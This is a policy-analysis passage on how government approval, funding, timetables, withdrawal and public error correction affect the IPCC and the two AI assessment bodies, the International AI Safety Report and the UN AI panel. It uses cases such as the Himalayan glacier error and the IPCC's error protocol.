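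The drawbacks of approval are better documented. The strongest evidence is for deletion, which researchers have measured and reporters described as it happened, and authors published what they had lost. Individual sentences show vagueness, but nobody has measured whether approved summaries are vaguer overall. Events in Berlin discredited the 2007 claim by John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on climate science, that governments had never changed any wording for political reasons. But most of the changes that Mach and colleagues examined seem to have been helpful or harmless.

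Delay would be a serious problem for an assessment of AI. Under the IPCC's rules, the last round of government comments should take at least eight weeks. With two weeks for revision and one for the session, approval takes about 11 weeks. In that time, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete would grow by about 60%, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

The drawbacks of government approval are fairly well established, but its benefit is plausible and mostly unproven. The benefit is most plausible when a treaty negotiation is coming, because governments then have an occasion to disown a finding or to be held to it. Nobody is negotiating an AI treaty on the basis of either AI assessment, so an AI panel would accept the drawbacks now for a benefit that might come later.

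### Comments without a veto

Both AI assessments have avoided these problems. The Safety Report's writers decide what to do with comments from government-nominated advisers, and the UN AI panel doesn't have to show governments a draft.

The Safety Report's arrangement is better in this respect. In the summary that Mach and colleagues studied most closely, written comments led to most of the changes, including most of those that improved clarity and rigour. The UN AI panel could get much of this benefit by giving all governments three weeks to comment on the draft of its annual report, then publishing the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does once a report is final. Readers could then see whether a government had asked the panel to remove a finding, and governments could show when the panel had ignored a sound correction.

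Some governments would rightly object that this gives them no real power. A panel can ignore a comment, but IPCC authors have to deal with every objection before their meeting ends. Mach and colleagues suspect this is why authors respond more fully in person. The panel could have its authors answer governments' questions about the draft at a public meeting and still decide the wording itself. The meeting would probably help smaller countries most if it were online and had interpreters throughout.

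### The two-thirds proposal

A group at Oxford proposed a compromise before the General Assembly had settled the UN AI panel's design. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted a council of 40 member states, which the Assembly would elect for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the annual report, and its text would stand unless the council changed it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the report as a whole, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. (The 40 members of the actual UN AI panel are individual experts, not states.)

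The main reason for the proposal was speed, since an AI panel has to report every year. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. A government can use a footnote to show that it disagrees with a paragraph without stopping everyone else.

Under the Oxford rule, changing a sentence would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 votes. A single determined government can hold up a sentence under consensus until the others delete or reword it, but under this rule it would get a footnote and the sentence would stay. If the rule had applied in Berlin, the countries that opposed the income groups would have needed 27 votes on a council of 40 to remove the charts.

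| | IPCC summary | Oxford proposal | The two AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a sentence | Every government must agree, and the authors must find it accurate | 27 of 40 states | The writers decide |
| Blocking a sentence | One government can, if it holds out | 27 of 40 states | No government can |
| Blocking the whole report | One government can, if it holds out | 14 of 40 states | No government can |
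| Adding a false statement | The authors can refuse it | 27 states could overrule the experts | The writers can refuse it |

The last two rows show weaknesses in the proposal. If 14 states withheld their approval, the report would have only 26 votes, one fewer than it needs, and the proposal has no fallback for this case. Fourteen states that could not remove a finding by amendment could therefore threaten to block the report unless the experts removed the finding. Such a group would not be hard to assemble on AI. In November 2026 the General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, well short of the 91 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

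The experts would also lose the power IPCC authors use most, the power to reject wording they consider wrong, because 27 of the council's 40 states could vote for it anyway. The main bloc of developing countries has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would have about 28 seats, enough to rewrite any sentence. It might not win that many seats or vote together, since Morse and colleagues wanted some seats for countries with leading AI industries and the bloc's members often disagree about AI. A government outside the bloc would still have reason to distrust any sentence the council changed.

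Recording a government's dissent in a footnote might discourage objections. In Madrid, Saudi Arabia gave way rather than stand alone in a footnote, and De Pryck and Hulme find the same reluctance among governments generally. Footnotes would not deter a government that is proud of its objection. The United States, which voted openly against the appointment of the UN AI panel's members, might be glad to have its dissent printed throughout the report. Limiting the length of footnotes and requiring them to cite evidence would keep them from dominating the report.

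Two changes would fix most of the proposal's problems. The experts could have the right to reject any amendment that the evidence does not support, if they publicly explained why. And if the council had not approved the report by a fixed date, the experts' text could be published anyway, with the governments' footnotes and a record of the vote. Governments would then have a formal way to register disagreement, which the UN AI panel does not now offer, and no group of them could stop the report.

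## Protecting the assessment from pressure through money, timetables and withdrawal

A government that cannot change an assessment's text, or would rather not try in public, can still weaken the assessment without disputing the evidence. It can replace the person in charge, delay the findings until after the decision they were meant to inform, stop funding the work, prevent its experts from taking part, or withdraw. The IPCC has faced all of these tactics.

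### Replacing the chair

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo about the IPCC. In it, he asked: "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist and the World Bank's chief scientist, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. The lobbyist also proposed keeping supporters of the previous administration out of decisions at IPCC meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002.

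That month the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, for the post. Governments elected him on 19 April with 76 votes, against 49 for Watson and seven for a third candidate. The memo shows what the lobbyist wanted, and the administration then did it, but this doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the decision. The United States also had only one vote, and many developing countries had their own reason to choose Pachauri, because nobody from a developing country had yet chaired the IPCC.

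Al Gore, the former vice-president, called Pachauri the "let's drag our feet" candidate. The IPCC's conclusion on the cause of warming became firmer under Pachauri, even if ExxonMobil had hoped for milder reports. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to very likely. The change of chair made little difference because the scientists who lead the working groups, not the chair, supervise the drafting.

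A new chair would matter much more at the International AI Safety Report, where the chair picks the writers and has the final say on the text. The British government appointed Bengio and could presumably appoint his successor. The members of the UN AI panel elect their own co-chairs, so governments cannot vote one out and would have to influence the choice of members beforehand. The UN Secretary-General recommends all 40 members. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will recommend the members who start in 2029. The United States and the other four permanent members of the Security Council can each veto a candidate for Secretary-General. They will care more about other issues than about an AI panel, but a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term may avoid nominating experts whom one of the five dislikes.

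### Six meetings without a timetable

Every five years the parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress in a global stocktake, which is meant to guide new national targets. The second stocktake ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Since January 2024 the IPCC's member governments have argued over whether all three main reports of the current cycle should be ready for it. Keating's *Q&A* (2026), written for the news site Carbon Brief, explains that they agreed that month to publish the final synthesis in 2029 but set no dates for the three main reports. They failed to agree on dates at the next four sessions, and failed for the sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

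They did narrow the choice to four options, which *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists as follows.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

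The report on physical science would come out by May 2028 under every option. The dispute is about the other two reports, which bear more directly on who should cut emissions and who should pay for adaptation.

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Without those reports, the stocktake would have to rely largely on ones from the previous cycle, which ended in 2023, and the next stocktake would not finish until 2033. In Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" because regions like hers need the science to save lives and livelihoods.

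Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting the faster schedule. Bomzan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports their reasons. India said it was concerned about the participation of scientists from developing countries. It also pointed out that, according to the chair's own paper, it was no longer feasible to finish all three reports by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. Saudi Arabia cited crowded approval sessions, overlapping reviews and the limited capacity of many governments, and objected to a plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Russia thought there was little risk that authors would drop out or the literature would go out of date if the work took longer.

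The argument about capacity has some merit, since most countries send very few delegates to IPCC sessions. But the least developed countries, which have some of the smallest delegations, want the faster schedule. That schedule is also not unusually fast. The IPCC chose its authors in August 2025, so option 1 would give those working on emissions about 37 months. The IPCC had originally planned about 39 months for the equivalent report in the previous cycle, which the pandemic delayed.

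Critics suspect that the real aim is to keep the reports out of the stocktake. Saudi Arabia and Russia, as major oil exporters, would have an obvious motive, but India and Kenya would not. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that the timetable was missing from the provisional agenda for the March 2026 session in Bangkok. The IPCC added it after countries including Algeria, China, Egypt, Kenya and India objected. Their objections would be odd if these governments only wanted to delay a decision.

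When a body decides by consensus and has no default date, a failure to agree favours those who want more time, whatever their motives. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Governments have now put off the decision until a session in Singapore in March 2027. By Skea's reckoning, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have therefore already got most of it.

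The IPCC had a chance to settle its timetable in 2017, when it considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates halfway, or writing special reports for each stocktake. The group it set up to choose between these options could not agree. An AI panel should fix its publication dates before anyone knows which government a particular date will suit, because delay would damage its reports far more than the IPCC's. The IPCC's report on emissions would come out ten months later under one of its proposed timetables than under another. If an AI report were delayed that long and not updated, models would be able to complete software tasks almost seven times as long as the report stated, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

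### How the timetable dispute reached the budget

A yearly budget has to fund particular meetings of authors and governments, so it implies a timetable. Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) reports that some governments objected to budget proposals because the proposals seemed to favour one schedule over another. The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that IPCC authors warned about the funding and the timetable in an open letter in November.

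Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the IPCC secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has on daily work or author meetings. A single determined government could therefore have stopped much of the IPCC's work by blocking the budget, without objecting to any finding.

Governments avoided this by agreeing on a partial budget for 2027 at an online session that ended early on 4 December 2026. Skea called it a "severe compromise". The IPCC said in its press release that work could continue on all planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes him from the newspaper *Le Figaro*.

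The online format kept some governments away, apparently unintentionally. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could take part. The UN AI panel should take this seriously, since it held over 60 virtual meetings before its preliminary report and only one plenary in person.

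### The United States leaves the IPCC and IPBES

The United States stopped taking part in IPCC sessions almost a year before it announced that it was leaving. It sent no delegation to the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, where governments settled the outlines of the three main reports. NASA also kept its chief scientist at the time, Kate Calvin, from attending, although she was the American co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions. The agency also ended a contract for some of the working group's support staff.

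On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN bodies and 35 others. The list includes the IPCC and IPBES, according to IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations*. The administration called the organisations "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*.

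Under the memorandum, all federal departments and agencies must take immediate steps to withdraw "as soon as possible". For UN bodies, the White House defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding to the extent the law permits. The memorandum lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, although two UN agencies founded it. The distinction probably matters little in practice, because no treaty obliges a government to attend IPCC sessions or pay for them. For the same reason, a later president could send a delegation back without Senate approval.

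The money is easier to replace than the people. The IPCC's annual budget is about $9 million, all from voluntary government contributions. e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that the value of its trust fund has fallen by roughly 30% in recent years. The article attributes the fall to uneven support from other countries as well as the loss of US money, so the 30% isn't the American share. The IPCC has been covering the gap from its reserves. A handful of wealthy countries could easily fill it, as European governments did when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, but they have been slow to do so this time. At the Bonn climate talks in mid-2026, the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said that only 19% of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service, though some of the rest was probably late.

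American scientists can still take part because observer organisations and members of the IPCC's bureau can also nominate authors, as EnviroNews Nigeria notes for one of the current reports. In 2025 a group of American universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which put forward candidates through the American Geophysical Union, an observer organisation. The 664 authors the IPCC chose that August included Americans. Ko Barrett, an American, was the IPCC's interim secretary in the autumn of 2026 and submitted the chair's paper on the timetable.

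Universities can't replace everything the US government supplied. Many leading climate scientists work for federal agencies, which the memorandum orders to stop participating. University authors need someone else to pay for their travel. The IPCC also loses the comments American officials sent on drafts, and one of the few delegations large enough to follow several meetings at once. The US absence could help or harm the summaries. The United States has sometimes helped authors defend a finding, but it also helped stop the 2018 climate talks from welcoming the report on 1.5°C.

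### The United States and the two AI assessments

The United States let the General Assembly create the UN AI panel without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. At the same meeting, on 26 August 2025, it called for a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American objection to the AI text.

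The United States hardened its public position within a month. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the list of members came before the Assembly in February 2026, Digital Watch reported, the United States requested a recorded vote, which it had not done in August 2025, and lost by 117 votes to 2.

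The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend that others do so, so her objection to it is weak if taken literally. But a government opposed to any global rules on AI still has a coherent reason to oppose the panel, because scientific assessments can lead to regulation. The IPCC's first report, for example, helped prepare the climate convention.

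The United States also did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its government nominated an adviser for the January 2025 edition but not for this one. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that, according to Bengio, American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The report lost no funding it depended on, and Americans still helped to write it. But the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, can now treat the report as other countries' work.

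The United States could do more harm to both AI assessments by withholding evidence than by withholding support. The administration could discourage American companies from answering questions, or stop its own AI testing centre from sharing results. It could also make it harder for people to attend the 2027 Global Dialogue, which the Assembly has scheduled for New York and where the UN AI panel will present its annual report. The US has agreed to admit people the UN invites to its headquarters, but it has refused visas before, including to the Palestinian president in 2025.

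### Who pays and staffs the UN AI panel

The General Assembly gave the panel a mandate but no budget. Its resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. The UN is cutting posts, so existing resources are limited. In July 2026 the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, and wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them.

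This is an unusually frank admission of dependence. The UN resolution requires donors to make their contributions public, but the preliminary report only names the four donors and doesn't list amounts. Losing a donor that gave a quarter of the money would be manageable, but losing one that gave 80% could stop the work, and the secretariat would know this even if the donor's officials never mentioned it. The panel should publish the amounts, how long each commitment lasts and any conditions.

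Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN bodies with mandates on AI compete for shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret rules to their own advantage. Member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and wanted to draw on a working group of many UN agencies instead. ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway, through its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, and other members of his staff handle the panel's fundraising and communications.

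ODET also promotes the UN's role in governing AI, so it gains if governments conclude that they need a UN forum. The panel's favourable comments on a UN-based platform for talks therefore suited ODET. The panel's members may well have reached that view on their own, and nothing public suggests that ODET proposed the wording, but a government that suspects it did has no way to check.

The panel has one good safeguard against this. The three people who helped edit and draft the report come from the United Nations University, and they report to the panel, not to ODET, on the substance of the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says this is meant to protect its scientific independence. The secretariat also includes nine rapporteurs from five other parts of the UN system, and the panel has not made clear whether the same rule covers them. Three of the nine work for UNESCO,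 which has its own standard on AI ethics, and the panel's subjects include how well such standards work.

The American memorandum of January 2026 lists the United Nations University, which employs the three drafters, among the organisations the United States is to leave. The university relies mainly on other donors, so this may not affect the drafters, but it shows how pressure can reach a panel through a body that few people associate with it.

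Finally, governments could use the panel's renewal to put pressure on it. The resolution allows the Assembly to decide at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The first comprehensive report is due in May 2027, so governments could be deciding the panel's future only months after reading its first full set of findings. A majority is unlikely to abolish a panel whose members it approved overwhelmingly. It is more likely to narrow the mandate, for instance by restricting the thematic briefs, and a panel that expects this might avoid awkward subjects in the May report. The Assembly could reduce this temptation by deciding early that any new terms will apply only from February 2029, when the current members' term ends.

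### The Safety Report's dependence on one host

The UK government commissioned the Safety Report and staffs its secretariat, but no treaty or resolution obliges it to continue. A new minister could end UK support in a single budget round without needing to persuade another country. Mila, the UK's partner in the secretariat, might be able to keep a smaller report going, but Mila depends partly on money from the governments of Canada and Quebec.

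A host can also influence an assessment through its own priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later the Safety Report also dropped bias when it narrowed its scope to frontier risks. There was a sensible reason for the change, and there is no evidence that a British official asked for it. Still, the institute's staff help to organise the drafts, and because they work on security, they will know the security literature best. The report would be easier to defend if the chair published his reasons for each change of scope when he made it.

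Relying on one host has helped the Safety Report come out quickly. Splitting the cost among, say, six governments would make the report less dependent on any one of them, but they would probably want a committee to oversee their money, which would slow the report down.

### What each protection can and cannot do

Existing bodies already use versions of most of the obvious protections.

| Protection | Existing example | What it cannot prevent |
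|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding for several years | The IPCC's trust fund pools contributions, though governments pay voluntarily and must agree on the budget | Donors declining to renew, or members refusing to approve spending |
| A cap on each donor's share | No country pays more than 22% of the contributions to the Montreal Protocol's trust fund | Several donors leaving at once |
| Fixed publication dates | The Montreal Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years | A thin report, if staff or data are missing |
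| Staff who answer to the experts | The UN AI panel's three drafters | Their employer ending their contracts |
| Nominations that bypass governments | Observer organisations at the IPCC; the UN AI panel's open call | A government forbidding its employees to serve, or refusing visas |

Pooling donations means that no donor can claim to have paid for a particular chapter. Commitments over several years stop a donor from reacting to a finding by cutting the next year's money. A reserve also helps. For example, a panel with an annual budget of $9 million and a 30% shortfall needs an extra $2.7 million a year, so a reserve equal to a full year's budget would last more than three years. That is often long enough to find new donors or wait for a change of government. But the IPCC's experience in 2026 shows that a reserve is useless if governments must agree before anyone can spend it. The secretariat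 should have standing permission to keep spending at the previous year's level until governments agree.

A cap on each donor's share only works if there are enough donors. With four donors, as the UN AI panel had in July, at least one must supply 25% or more of the money. A cap of 20% requires at least five donors, and a cap of 10% at least ten. A new panel that set a strict cap might have to turn down money it needed. It could instead start with a cap of 40% and lower it as more donors joined. A cap would not protect the panel if Germany, Japan and Spain all cut foreign spending in the same recession.

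Fixed publication dates would have helped most in the IPCC's present dispute, because they make publication the default, and governments that want a delay must persuade the others to agree. The UN AI panel already has something close to this, since it must present its annual report at a Dialogue that the Assembly schedules. The Assembly could still move the Dialogue, so the panel should announce that it will publish on a set date even if the meeting is late. With a deadline, though, authors who run out of time may leave out whatever they have not finished checking.

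When staff report to the experts, it is harder for a host to rewrite a draft quietly. Nominations from outside government kept American universities in the IPCC after their government had left. Neither arrangement gives much help to a scientist who works for the government that is leaving, or who fears losing a grant for taking part.

No rule can stop a government from leaving a panel, but the panel can give it reasons to stay. A government that leaves the IPCC gives up the right to object to sentences in the summary, and may later have to negotiate over text that its rivals helped to shape. Governments have no such right over the UN AI panel's text, so the United States loses very little by staying away. The panel can instead offer practical help, such as early briefings and answers to officials' questions, and keep offering it to the United States whatever the current administration thinks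 of the UN.

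## Correcting errors in public

A government that wants to ignore an assessment can point to its mistakes, and a long report almost always contains some. Suppose a report makes 10,000 checkable statements, each 99.9% likely to be right. It should contain about 10 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even a 50% chance of no errors would require each statement to be 99.993% likely to be right. A panel therefore needs a way to correct its reports. The IPCC had no formal process for this when it most needed one.

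### Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change ran to 938 pages. One paragraph in the chapter on Asia, quoted in Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, said that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, at the present rate, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high". Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. Graham Cogley, a Canadian glacier researcher, and three colleagues wrote in *Science* in January 2010 that the glaciers would have to melt about 25 times as fast as they did in 1960–1999 to disappear by 2035.

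The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. That article was based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain and concerned only the central and eastern Himalayas. In the next sentence, the IPCC said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Cogley and his colleagues traced those figures to a 1996 report about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. Somebody had apparently miscopied the year as 2035, and nobody who repeated the figures checked the original.

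In review, Japan's government called the statement very important and asked how certain it was. Another reviewer, the Israeli ecologist David Saltz, pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 and also cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. The authors conceded in their written reply that they had not cleared this up, but both sentences stayed. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on the IPCC's separate report on physical science, later said that he had warned colleagues in 2006. The snow and ice chapter in his report gave no such date, so comparing the two reports would have exposed the problem.

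In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by a retired government geologist, V. K. Raina, who saw no sign of abnormal retreat in the Himalayas. Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Raina probably understated the retreat, since most Himalayan glaciers were shrinking, but India was right to doubt the date. The BBC reported Cogley's objections in early December, and RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010) acknowledges that a climate scientist's blog post also flagged the claim that month. The IPCC began a review only after *New Scientist* reported in January that the claim came from one of the magazine's own old interviews (Vaughan, 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*).

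The IPCC's leaders issued a statement on 20 January 2010, 72 days after the Indian paper. The IPCC (2010) said that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and did not properly follow the rules on evidence. It expressed regret and identified both places where the text appeared, the chapter and a box in the technical summary. It also said, correctly, that the broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers and water supplies was sound. But the statement did not mention the year 2035, call the claim wrong or give a better estimate of how long the glaciers would last.

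### The Netherlands and the Dutch audit

Within weeks the IPCC had to admit a second error. The chapter on Europe said that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The correct figure was 26%. Another 29% was at risk of river flooding, so 55% was the total share at risk of flooding. The Dutch government's environmental agency, PBL, had supplied the wrong wording and publicly accepted the blame. The mistake did not affect the chapter's conclusions, but after the glacier error journalists were looking for others.

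The Dutch parliament wanted an audit, and the environment minister gave the job to PBL. The choice was awkward because PBL had supplied one of the errors, some of its staff had worked on IPCC reports, and one of the audit's two editors had co-edited the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions. The audit covered a different report, though, the one on impacts. The auditors examined its eight regional chapters and 32 statements about regional impacts in the summaries. The IPCC's authors answered their questions but had no part in writing the audit, according to IISD.

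*Assessing an IPCC assessment* (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, July 2010) found no significant errors in the 32 statements and nothing that undermined the main conclusions, but it said that some statements needed a better explanation of their basis. It found a few more mistakes in the chapters, mostly small. The most notable was a projected 50–60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa, which came from misreading a study.

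The audit provided little evidence about the rest of the IPCC's work. Even if the 32 statements had been a random sample from a much larger set, finding no significant errors would have shown only that the rate of such errors in the full set was below about 9% (at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, and the auditors did not cover the reports on physical science or on cutting emissions.

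The errors about the glaciers, the Netherlands and the anchovies all overstated the effects of climate change or a country's exposure to them. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Critics in early 2010 were also looking mainly for exaggeration. The low sea-level range in the IPCC's 2007 physical science report did not count as an error, because the IPCC had stated what the range left out.

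PBL had a stronger point about emphasis. The summaries singled out the most important negative impacts, as governments had agreed beforehand. PBL advised the IPCC to add the full range of effects and an analysis of worst cases. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the report, asked whether he should have emphasised "trivial positive impacts" when the main ones were all negative, according to Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*. Both positions are defensible, but readers can only judge such a selection if the authors disclose it.

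Other experts disputed some of the audit's corrections. The IPCC had written that 75 to 250 million Africans would be at risk of water stress by 2020, and PBL thought the figures should be 90 to 220 million. Nigel Arnell, who had worked on the water chapter, replied that PBL had read too much into the evidence by narrowing the range. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called the audit valuable overall but said it was in "obvious error" about hurricane losses (Pielke (2010)).

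A panel also needs a procedure for showing publicly that an alleged error is not one. In January 2010 *The Sunday Times* accused the IPCC of using an unfounded claim about how sensitive the Amazon rainforest was to lower rainfall. The IPCC had cited a weak source, but published research supported the claim, and the newspaper retracted the article that June.

### The science academies' review

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri jointly asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's science academies, to review the IPCC. The review covered the IPCC's procedures, not its conclusions about the climate, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) explains. The council's *Climate Change Assessments, Review of the Processes & Procedures of the IPCC* (2010), published on 30 August, judged the assessment process successful overall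 but criticised the IPCC's slow and inadequate response to the errors.

The Council also explained how the authors could have ignored good comments on the glaciers. Reviewers had sent about 90,000 comments on the IPCC's 2007 reports, and the authors had to answer all of them, so a serious objection could get no more attention than a spelling correction. The Council wanted review editors to pick out the most important issues and make sure the authors dealt with them.

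The IPCC carried out many of the recommendations within two years, though it changed some of them.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between plenaries, with some members from outside | Created one in 2011, made up of its own officials |
| An executive director to run the secretariat | Kept the existing post of secretary |
| Stronger review editors, and full written replies only to the main comments | Strengthened the guidance for review editors, but authors still answer every comment |
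| Consistent terms for uncertainty in all working groups | Issued common guidance |
| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| A communications strategy that allows quick responses | Adopted one in 2012 |

The most important omission is the lack of outsiders on the executive committee. They would be useful when an error embarrasses the IPCC's leaders, as one did in January 2010, because they would have less reason to defend the report.

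### The stolen emails

The glacier error was separate from "Climategate", though people often mention the two together. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, a hacker whom the police never identified broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and released more than 1,000 emails to and from its climate researchers. Some of the researchers had been IPCC authors, but the emails revealed no error in an IPCC report and did not concern the Himalayas. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating temperature data, keeping opposing papers out of the IPCC's report and evading requests for information.

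A committee of the British parliament and two panels that the university had set up all reported in 2010. Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, led the longest inquiry, which concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt and found nothing that undermined the IPCC's conclusions. To test the claim that the researchers had hidden or altered data, Russell's team downloaded public temperature records, wrote its own program and got similar results within two days. The university had chosen Russell, so any assurance from him was less convincing than this test, which a sceptic could repeat.

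Russell was much more critical about openness. He found a "consistent pattern" of both the scientists and the university not being open enough. One researcher had asked colleagues to delete emails about the 2007 IPCC report. Russell also judged a graph from 1999 misleading because it did not show that two kinds of temperature data had been joined. The scientists had been honest, but they had treated requests for data as harassment, which gave people a reason to suspect them.

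An AI panel should expect someone to leak its private messages one day. The UN AI panel does most of its work online, and governments and companies have strong reasons to want its drafts. If the panel routinely published reviewers' comments and its replies to them, a leak would reveal much less.

### What happened to public trust

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from over 80% to 74%. Many of those who had heard about the emails said the story made them trust climate scientists less. The loss of trust was concentrated among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views.

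The researchers surveyed different people each time, more than a year apart, so they could not separate the effect of the emails from that of other events. Unemployment had risen sharply, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession explained much of the fall in concern. People who already distrusted climate science may also have paid more attention to the emails and then named them as the reason for their distrust. Above all, the second survey ended in early January 2010, before the IPCC admitted the glacier error, so it could not measure how that admission affected trust.

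In 2014, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied both events using worldwide data on internet searches. Searches for terms that suggested scepticism about climate change rose steeply after each event, but the researchers found no effect lasting more than a few months. Search data reflects what people are curious about and is a poor substitute for asking them whom they trust. The public's views may also matter less to a panel than those of a few hundred officials and journalists, which neither study measured.

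In a 2016 experiment by Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme, readers of a flawed science blog post rated the blogger as more honest and better-intentioned if he pointed out the flaw himself than if another scientist did. A government that dislikes a panel may be less forgiving. But critics will probably find any serious error in a prominent report, so the panel's only choice is usually whether to announce it first.

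### How the IPCC handles an alleged error now

The IPCC adopted its error protocol in May 2011 and amended the deadlines in 2013. The current text, IPCC (2011), works as follows for an error in a chapter:

1. Anyone can email the secretariat. The form of words on the IPCC's *Error Protocol* page asks for a name, telephone number, organisation and country, and for the page and line of the alleged error.
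2. The secretariat records the claim in an internal system and sends it to the current leaders of the working group. They can close the case only if they all agree that it needs no action.
3. Otherwise they ask the chapter's lead authors. If the authors agree that there is a typographical error, staff post a correction. For other agreed errors, the authors draft one and the working group's leaders approve it. If the authors lack the expertise, a team including at least two outsiders has two months to propose a correction.
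4. If the authors deny the error, the leaders have two months to appoint a small review group, which then has two months to report.
5. If the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three independent experts. They have another two months to propose what to do.
6. If this also fails, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", signed by the chair. It describes the claim and says that the question must wait for a later assessment.

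A correction to the summary for policymakers also needs the approval of member governments, though they can leave this to the executive committee. The IPCC posts corrections on its website and informs the person who reported the error.

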